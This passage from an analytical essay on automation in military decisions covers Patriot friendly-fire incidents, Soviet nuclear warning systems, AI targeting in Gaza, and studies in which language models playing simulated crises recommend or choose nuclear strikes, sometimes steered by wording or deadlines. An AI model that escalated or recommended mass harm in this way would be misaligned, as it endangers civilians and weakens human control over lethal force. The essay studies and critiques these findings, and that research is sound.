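Fifteen years later, Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people, and in a third incident an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery.

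On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists a chain of causes:

- The software's criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
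- The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and it attributed the misidentification to the failed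 transponder. The British board gave much more weight to the software criteria, the rules and the training. Its findings are more useful for deciding who should hold authority, because a crew can follow every rule and still add nothing to the machine's decision.

In the next incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American F-16 fighter, and the pilot bombed its radar, believing that the battery was an enemy missile site, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Patriot launched no missile, but its mistake was enough to make the pilot open fire.

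On 2 April a battery near Karbala mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The centre ordered two missiles fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

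Agreement of this kind is good evidence only if the errors are independent. If two batteries each independently mistook one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, both would mistake the same aircraft only once in a million. If both ran the same software with the same flaw, the second report would add almost nothing to the first. The official summary did not explain the misclassification, so a shared flaw is plausible but not established.

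The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones. A classifier that recognised every real missile and mistook only one in 4,000 friendly flights for a missile would have raised about ten false alarms and nine true ones over the war's 41,000 flights. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time.

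The board wanted crews to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for protected return corridors for aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004, the RAF was putting the British recommendations into effect.

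More control would have helped the crew only if they also had better information, because a person who has a veto but cannot see the wider airspace has little reason to use the veto.

### How the Army and Navy divided authority

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to compare organisations because the two systems have similar capabilities. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews had so little time to respond to ballistic missiles. Critics complained that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the wrong target. One researcher they quote concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, blamed a complex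 mix of human and machine failures.

The Navy relied more on the crew than on automation. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty. It advised sending other aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if there was no time and no correct IFF reply, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy. Under the greatest time pressure, the Navy's human-centred approach therefore also relied on a fixed rule that favoured shooting.

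Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. The comparison can't show which is safer, because the two services faced different threats and a few disasters are weak evidence of error rates. It does suggest that each approach needs its own safeguards. Patriot crews needed practice in recognising when the software was wrong, while the Vincennes crew needed someone to check spoken reports against the screen.

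### The cost of hitting the wrong aircraft

None of the criteria that the inquiries describe for classifying a track includes the cost of a mistake. As with the bank's card payments, the right choice depends on that cost as well as on the odds. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *H* the harm if a hostile weapon gets through, and *F* the harm of destroying a friendly or civilian aircraft. Leaving aside the option of waiting, firing does less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when:

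*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If *H* is 100 and *F* is 25, the crew should fire at anything more than 20% likely to be hostile. If *F* is 400 instead, they should hold fire until they are more than 80% sure. In the invented Patriot example, an alarm was right a little under half the time, so it would justify firing when *F* is 25 but not when *F* is 400.

A missile's warhead gives a rough estimate of the harm it would do to a ship. The harm of shooting down an airliner includes the passengers' deaths, the other government's response, and any loss of neutral countries' tolerance for the patrols. Shooting down a British jet could make an ally less willing to fly near American batteries. People can reasonably disagree about the size of these political harms.

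Someone still has to decide, openly or not, how to weigh the deaths of friendly pilots against missed missiles. Designers who broaden the missile criteria accept more of those deaths in return for fewer missed missiles. The United States made a similar choice in the Gulf after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987. Its revised rules emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. This protected American sailors but moved some of the risk onto everyone who flew nearby, in a region where air corridors covered at least half of the navigable water and more than 1,700 commercial flights could pass in a week.

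Fogarty's inquiry proposed that Washington tell Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft crossing between Iranian airspace and the Gulf to be harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. The rule would have reduced another such choice to a single number that software could easily apply. But it would have made Iranian airlines responsible for avoiding American missiles, and General Crist rejected the proposal, noting that the International Civil Aviation Organization was already handling the relevant issues.

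### Missile salvoes and drone swarms

The case for delegation is stronger when many weapons arrive at once. Suppose a crew needs 30 seconds to check a track, and 20 drones and missiles arrive over four minutes. The crew has time to check only eight, so the other 12 get through if the crew must check each track before approving a shot. Approving shots without checking would not prevent the system from firing on friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake.

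Kuwait's air defences faced mixed attacks of this kind during the 2026 war with Iran. They intercepted missiles and drones even after the April ceasefire had begun, according to PBS's *US military accuses Iran of ceasefire violation*. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot needed its automatic design to handle heavy attacks. But it also expected future wars to involve missile and air defence engagements at the same time, and friendly aircraft are also in the sky during such engagements.

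Recent friendly fire incidents don't show that people are the safer choice in such conditions. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. New Lines Magazine's *Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* cites that case and draws a lesson about AI from the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. All six Americans aboard survived. The Kuwaiti case is a poor example of machine error, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed responsible, which suggests a pilot's mistake. Binnie's (2026) *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* reports that Iranian pilots later claimed their intrusion had caused the confusion.

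The case for delegation is therefore strongest for defence against weapons that move unlike any friendly or civilian aircraft, in airspace that commanders have cleared of other traffic. A ballistic missile falling steeply towards a base meets the first condition. A slow drone may be harder to tell from a light aircraft. An anti-radiation missile can resemble a descending jet, and a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado after mistaking it for such a missile.

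Both systems fire automatically only at tracks that meet set parameters, so commanders can already limit what they delegate. They could allow automatic fire against fast, steeply falling objects and require a person's approval for everything else. Commanders make much of the judgment in advance when they choose these settings, so the settings need an end date or a person responsible for changing them. A rule that is reasonable while the airspace is closed could lead the system to shoot down an airliner once commercial flights resume.

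## Nuclear warning, launch authority and simulated crises

The Aegis and Patriot air-defense systems can fire missiles without a human command. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began running VRYAN, a computer program that could only produce a score. The name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and historians usually call the wider intelligence effort RYaN. About once a month, reports based on the program went to the Politburo, the small committee that governed the Soviet Union. These reports may have added to Soviet leaders' fear of an American nuclear attack.

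### A score for the balance of power

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015, explains how the program worked. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack by surprise if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they set out to measure it. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it.

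| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score measured the Soviet Union's relative power, but the Politburo needed to know whether Washington intended to attack. The analysts only assumed that relative power indicated intent, and the score could not test that assumption. A fall in Soviet currency reserves, for example, might have lowered the score without any change in American plans.

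The score may have been roughly right about strength, so better data would not have solved this problem. The board cited American simulations suggesting that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required.

The Politburo kept all formal authority, but it depended on the KGB for the assessment. In the late 1970s the KGB reportedly warned that it could not evaluate the strategic balance without such a model. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to them.

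KGB officers abroad were meanwhile looking for signs of an attack, and some of what they found was misleading. The FBI noted that American agencies running double agents had passed on material that could suggest preparations for a pre-emptive strike. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did not respond. The board thought that they were right not to, but that they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

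The board could not tell how much the program contributed to Soviet leaders' fear. It found no evidence that the Soviet military had tied the score to its war plans, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe. Soviet doctrine held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, which made a falling score more dangerous. But the General Staff had concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

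American analysts made a different mistake in 1984, when they confidently told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war. The board recommended that, on questions this serious, analysts should set out a few competing explanations, each with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. If the KGB had written its reports this way, it would have had to consider that the United States might be much stronger and still have no plan to attack.

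### Petrov and the false alarm

A missile alarm would have left the Politburo minutes to decide what to do, rather than the weeks a low score would have allowed. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that Soviet radars alone gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Satellites that could detect launches raised this to about 30 minutes in 1983. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO introduced in Europe late that year cut the warning for Moscow to about eight minutes. Once officers had confirmed an attack, the leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders. At most three politicians could authorise a launch, and the General Secretary could do it alone if time was very short.

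On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained to The Washington Post that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

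Petrov could neither launch missiles nor forbid a launch. Like the air warfare adviser on the Vincennes, he passed information to people with more authority, but unlike the computer, he had an idea of what an American first strike would be for, and he checked the information against it. His idea could have been wrong. Soviet planners feared that Pershing II missiles could hit command posts around Moscow with little or no warning, and such a strike might not have needed many missiles.

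The radars were a better check because they detected missiles differently from the satellites, and so were unlikely to produce the same error. But waiting for them would have taken about 17 of the 30 minutes.

Petrov admitted he had not been sure. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and thought others might have reported an attack. His superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation. The case is good evidence that a person can correct a warning system, but it doesn't show how often other duty officers would.

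### What Perimeter may do by itself

Soviet leaders also had to worry that they might die or hesitate before sending the codes that unlocked the missiles. Three General Secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, seemed to question in print whether the ageing leadership could decide in time whether to launch.

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Its basic purpose, which is well documented, was to deliver launch orders if normal communications failed. Special rockets would fly over the country and broadcast the orders by radio to the surviving missiles. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described the system publicly in 1993. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it was still in service.

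Accounts differ on how automated the Soviet Perimeter system is. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) relies partly on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system. In this account, the leadership must first activate Perimeter in a crisis. It then checks for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it finds both, a few officers in a deep bunker can launch the command rockets. Hoffman writes that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. Some former Soviet officials said after the Cold War that sensors could trigger the launch directly. Outsiders have not inspected the system, and Russia may have changed it since.

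If Hoffman's account is right, people make the final choice, but the machine determines when a few junior officers receive authority that normally belongs to the head of state. Those officers would have no one to consult and little information beyond the sensor readings.

Yarynich nevertheless thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who trusts it does not have to launch on a warning alone, because retaliation will follow even if he waits and is killed. In a case like Petrov's, he could wait half an hour to see whether any missiles arrived. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred the United States, but it could have reassured Soviet leaders. Delegating one decision in advance may therefore give people more time to make another, provided the sensors and the officers work as planned.

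### Crisis games with language models

No country has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, so there is very little data on how such a crisis would develop. James Johnson, a strategy scholar writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that AI would have to depend on synthetic simulations to predict how adversaries would react. Researchers also have to invent crises to study how language models would behave in them.

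In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. The nations could send messages and choose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, while another model described the consequences. Each simulation began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, which was often sudden and hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

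The models played without human oversight, although Rivera and colleagues thought governments were more likely to use them as advisers. The researchers warned that officials overloaded with information might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge.

The game had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with models including GPT-4 in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. The simulated players barely engaged with one another, and the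 models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences.

Both studies used models that are long out of date. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 to see which targets they would attack. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. A measure of the civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that an armed force choosing among models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

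### Payne's nuclear duels

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games over 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

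In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the steps above that level are only threats. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a rule simulating accidents turned GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear actions into full war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

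GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, and it escalated far more under deadlines. Payne suggests that safety training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that time pressure could overcome this reluctance. He also concludes that the models had not absorbed the human taboo against any use of nuclear weapons.

The rules of the game weaken both conclusions. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Deaths did not count toward victory or defeat. A model could therefore learn from earlier turns that restraint lost territory.

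The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario with a deadline, the players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action" and that hesitation meant certain destruction. In another, they read that losing would end their government and that they must consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the other instructions. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its assigned role as the aggressor and a warning in its briefing that the opportunity might not come again. That looks at least as much like following instructions as like indifference to nuclear war.

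### When the goal is a few lines of text

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to a single decision. Nine models each advised a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders "expect" it to win, and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times, for a total of 3,240 runs.

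In one scenario the country was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch. With the prompt in English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. With the same prompt in Japanese, Sonnet never launched. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction about which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

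Some models evidently took human life into account even though the written goal left it out, and a sentence about language could weaken or strengthen this concern. But a high launch rate is hard to interpret, because many people would also launch in a board game with these rules, where nobody dies. Touchent chose the board-game framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but those refusals might be a better guide to how the models would behave in a real crisis than their choices in the game.

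The largest study found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

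The models' advice often changed between runs. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. A minister who sees a single answer cannot know whether another run would have produced the opposite advice. Consistency isn't a sign of safety either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

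The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to national survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points, though for most models the change was not statistically significant.

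Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as private messages or conditional offers. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses on arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare one model under different instructions.

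| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through up to 40 turns | Reached the level of nuclear strikes in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country before time runs out, often with its survival at stake | Reached that level in every game |
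| Touchent, in English | Help a country win a board game in which launching guarantees victory | Launched in every run |

The percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many more chances to escalate than a single question does. Even so, they range from under 2% to 100%, so no single figure describes GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Each result depends on both the model and the particular text and rules it was given.

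Simulated crises can still reveal weaknesses in AI models. Researchers can use them to compare models on identical instructions and to find cases where a small change in wording reverses the advice. But they can't show what a model would recommend to a real government, whose aims include keeping its allies, limiting deaths and preserving the country, and whose ministers disagree about how much each aim matters.

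The results deserve attention even though the goals were so short, because Rivera and colleagues expect that military users will also give models their goals and background in writing. A hurried staff officer might well type that the leadership expects to win and leave out everything else it wants because that seems too obvious to mention. The advice would then serve the goal in the prompt, and the president might never see the prompt.

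### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has such weapons, and North Korea.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement with no means of verification. It covered only the final decision, so the Politburo of 1983 would have complied with it even while receiving VRYAN's score every month. Perimeter would probably comply if officers in the bunker make the final decision, but not if sensors can trigger the launch.

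Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. He said it should not "be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

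Bessent's description covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is less precise than the 2024 statement. He spoke first of "any" military decision and then only of "major" actions and operations. It is unclear whether a Patriot battery that fires automatically at one incoming missile is taking a major action, or whether a thousand small strikes together count as one.

"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer approves each target, approves a list of targets or only switches the system on. The machine would only advise in the first case but would have delegated authority in the last. Either government could also formally comply with the agreement by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends, and the other would find this very hard to detect.

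Neither understanding, as reported, sets a minimum time for the human decision, so a president who approved a launch in the last minute of an eight-minute warning would satisfy both.

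## Target recommendations in Gaza

How long a person spends on a decision is also central to the dispute over Israel's bombing of Gaza. Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took more than 250 hostages. In the war that followed, Israeli intelligence officers used two systems to help find targets. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to attack, and Lavender suggests people. Officially, both systems only advise, but some officers who used Lavender said they approved almost all of its suggestions.

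### From data to a proposed target

The Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. It relies on hundreds of predictive algorithms, according to Ynet's *Man replaced by machine*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation of December 2024. Small changes in years of satellite images of a field might suggest that Hamas had buried a rocket launcher there, and the software cut a week of this analysis to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank", according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation.

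As officers describe it, Lavender learns which features are common in data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then looks for those features in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phone numbers or addresses. People who score above a threshold become potential targets.

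Officers still had to find these people. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" that sent an alert when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing.

### Approval in 20 seconds

At first, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its picks by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

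A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each junior target and had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work.

In those 20 seconds, B. made sure that the target was a man, because neither group has women in its military wing. An officer could do this by listening to a voice. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and this check could not catch any of those. To catch them, the officer needed different evidence, such as a recent sighting of the person carrying the phone, rather than more time to listen.

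The evidence doesn't support an estimate that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, which comes from applying the sample's 10% error rate to all 37,000 people marked. B. said the total rose and fell with the threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. The error rate may therefore have been higher when the total peaked than it was in the sample. A person's presence on the list also doesn't show that the army attacked them.

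### The military's account and later reporting

Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), reject most of this. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Their longer public account, last updated in October 2026, describes three human decisions. An analyst examines the evidence independently and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike and forbid analysts from relying on either tool alone.

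Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the 20 seconds may have been only one step in a longer process. He adds that such tools can find intelligence an analyst would have missed, so an army might sometimes break the law by not using them. B. does describe a later step, but it was a check on the expected harm to bystanders and would not have caught a man wrongly marked as a militant. Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used the systems, and he found the reports of unchecked approvals troubling.

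The IDF mostly describes its procedures, while the officers describe what they did early in the war, so both accounts could be accurate if officers departed from the procedures. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender estimates who is a militant, and later reporting supports the officers' account. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

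The 20-second figure has weaker support because it comes from one officer, though others described the same minimal check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

The Post also reported that, according to a former senior officer, commanders often received reports that did not make clear whether a finding came from a human source or from AI. Commanders who don't know which it was cannot allow for the software's known faults. An internal audit had found, for example, that software could not tell ordinary talk about watermelons from Hamas's use of the word as code for a bomb.

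### The threshold and the civilian limit

How many strikes followed from Lavender's scores depended on two numbers that people chose, the threshold for marking someone as a target and the number of civilian deaths the army would accept for each target. The head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, said in a 2023 lecture that his staff ranked the results and then set the threshold. B. said that on days when targets ran out, superiors shouted for more and officers attacked at a lower threshold.

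In this invented example, 950 of the 1,000 people who score 90 or more are militants, as are 1,500 of the 2,000 who score between 80 and 89. In each group, half live with four civilians and half with 12, and a strike on a home kills everyone inside. Commanders who accept up to five bystander deaths per target can attack only the smaller households, while those who accept up to 15 can attack both.

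| Threshold | Bystander deaths accepted per target | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed, including people wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 500 | 475 | 2,025 |
| 90 | 15 | 1,000 | 950 | 8,050 |
| 80 | 5 | 1,500 | 1,225 | 6,275 |
| 80 | 15 | 3,000 | 2,450 | 24,550 |

The software is identical in all four rows. Between the first row and the last, the number of militants killed rises about fivefold and the number of civilians killed twelvefold. The lower threshold also makes an earlier accuracy test misleading. At a threshold of 90, 95% of the people the software marks are militants, but at 80 only 82% are, because a quarter of the people added are civilians.

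In the real war, +972 Magazine's sources put the early limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The limit fell to five at one point, which one source, B., said made attacks difficult because whole families were often at home. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found a similar limit. According to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the Times reported that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, and that the military halved the limit for low-level targets from November 2023. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. By comparison, General Peter Gersten said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero in the American campaign against the Islamic State.

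A strict limit protects only the civilians officers know about, and the army often used mobile phone activity to estimate how many civilians were present. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that tools using phone data could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that few or no civilians were in an area. The estimate might miss a family whose phones had no power.

In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". This explanation fits the threshold and the civilian limit well. It fits the misidentified phone users less well because the software was wrong about them, although people had decided to accept such errors without checking.

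Some of these decisions never reached senior commanders. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision. A source quoted by Common Dreams said the army judged officers by how many targets they produced, which also gave them a reason to value quantity.

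That count was a measured goal, but it left out what the war was supposed to achieve, so concerns about the longer term could not lower anyone's score. B. came to believe that the bombing would help Hamas recruit from bereaved families years later. Another officer, A., said nobody had thought about what to do after the war.

### When targets are no longer scarce

Better checks would reduce mistaken strikes but would not limit the number of correct ones. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) sets out an argument about this that Shereshevsky developed with Yuval Shany, another law scholar. The argument doesn't depend on automation bias, and Shereshevsky's own experiment found none in decisions to approve strikes.

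International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. It permits but does not require attacks on enemy fighters. Armies have often done less damage than the law allows, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they could not attack every target. If human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 a day, the software gives the army more than 180 times as many targets to choose from.

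The law requires attackers to weigh civilian harm separately for each attack, so total destruction could grow enormously even if every strike were lawful. A limit on the total has to come from policy. According to the Times, Israel had limited how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, but removed that limit after 7 October.

The argument also helps explain why Israel and its critics disagree about whether its targeting policy changed. The IDF told the Guardian that its legal policy on who is a lawful target had stayed the same. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long process to identify each one and find where he lived, but that after 7 October it treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. The law may have allowed attacks on junior militants all along, but the army had never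 tried to find tens of thousands of them.

Shany and Shereshevsky propose stricter rules on civilian harm for strikes that rely on this kind of software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. They also consider building restraint into the software and changing the law on when states may go to war. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by hiding more forces among civilians.

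The Gaza case suggests two further difficulties. First, commanders can treat a fixed limit as permission to kill up to that number, and A. said his superiors presented the limit of 20 this way. Second, a rule for software-assisted strikes requires someone to know which strikes used the software, and the Post's sources said commanders often could not tell. A daily limit on civilian harm from all strikes would avoid the second problem, because it would apply however the army found the target.

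Existing law covers part of the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument would apply to a 20-second approval that skipped feasible checks, but it would not prevent thousands of carefully checked attacks.

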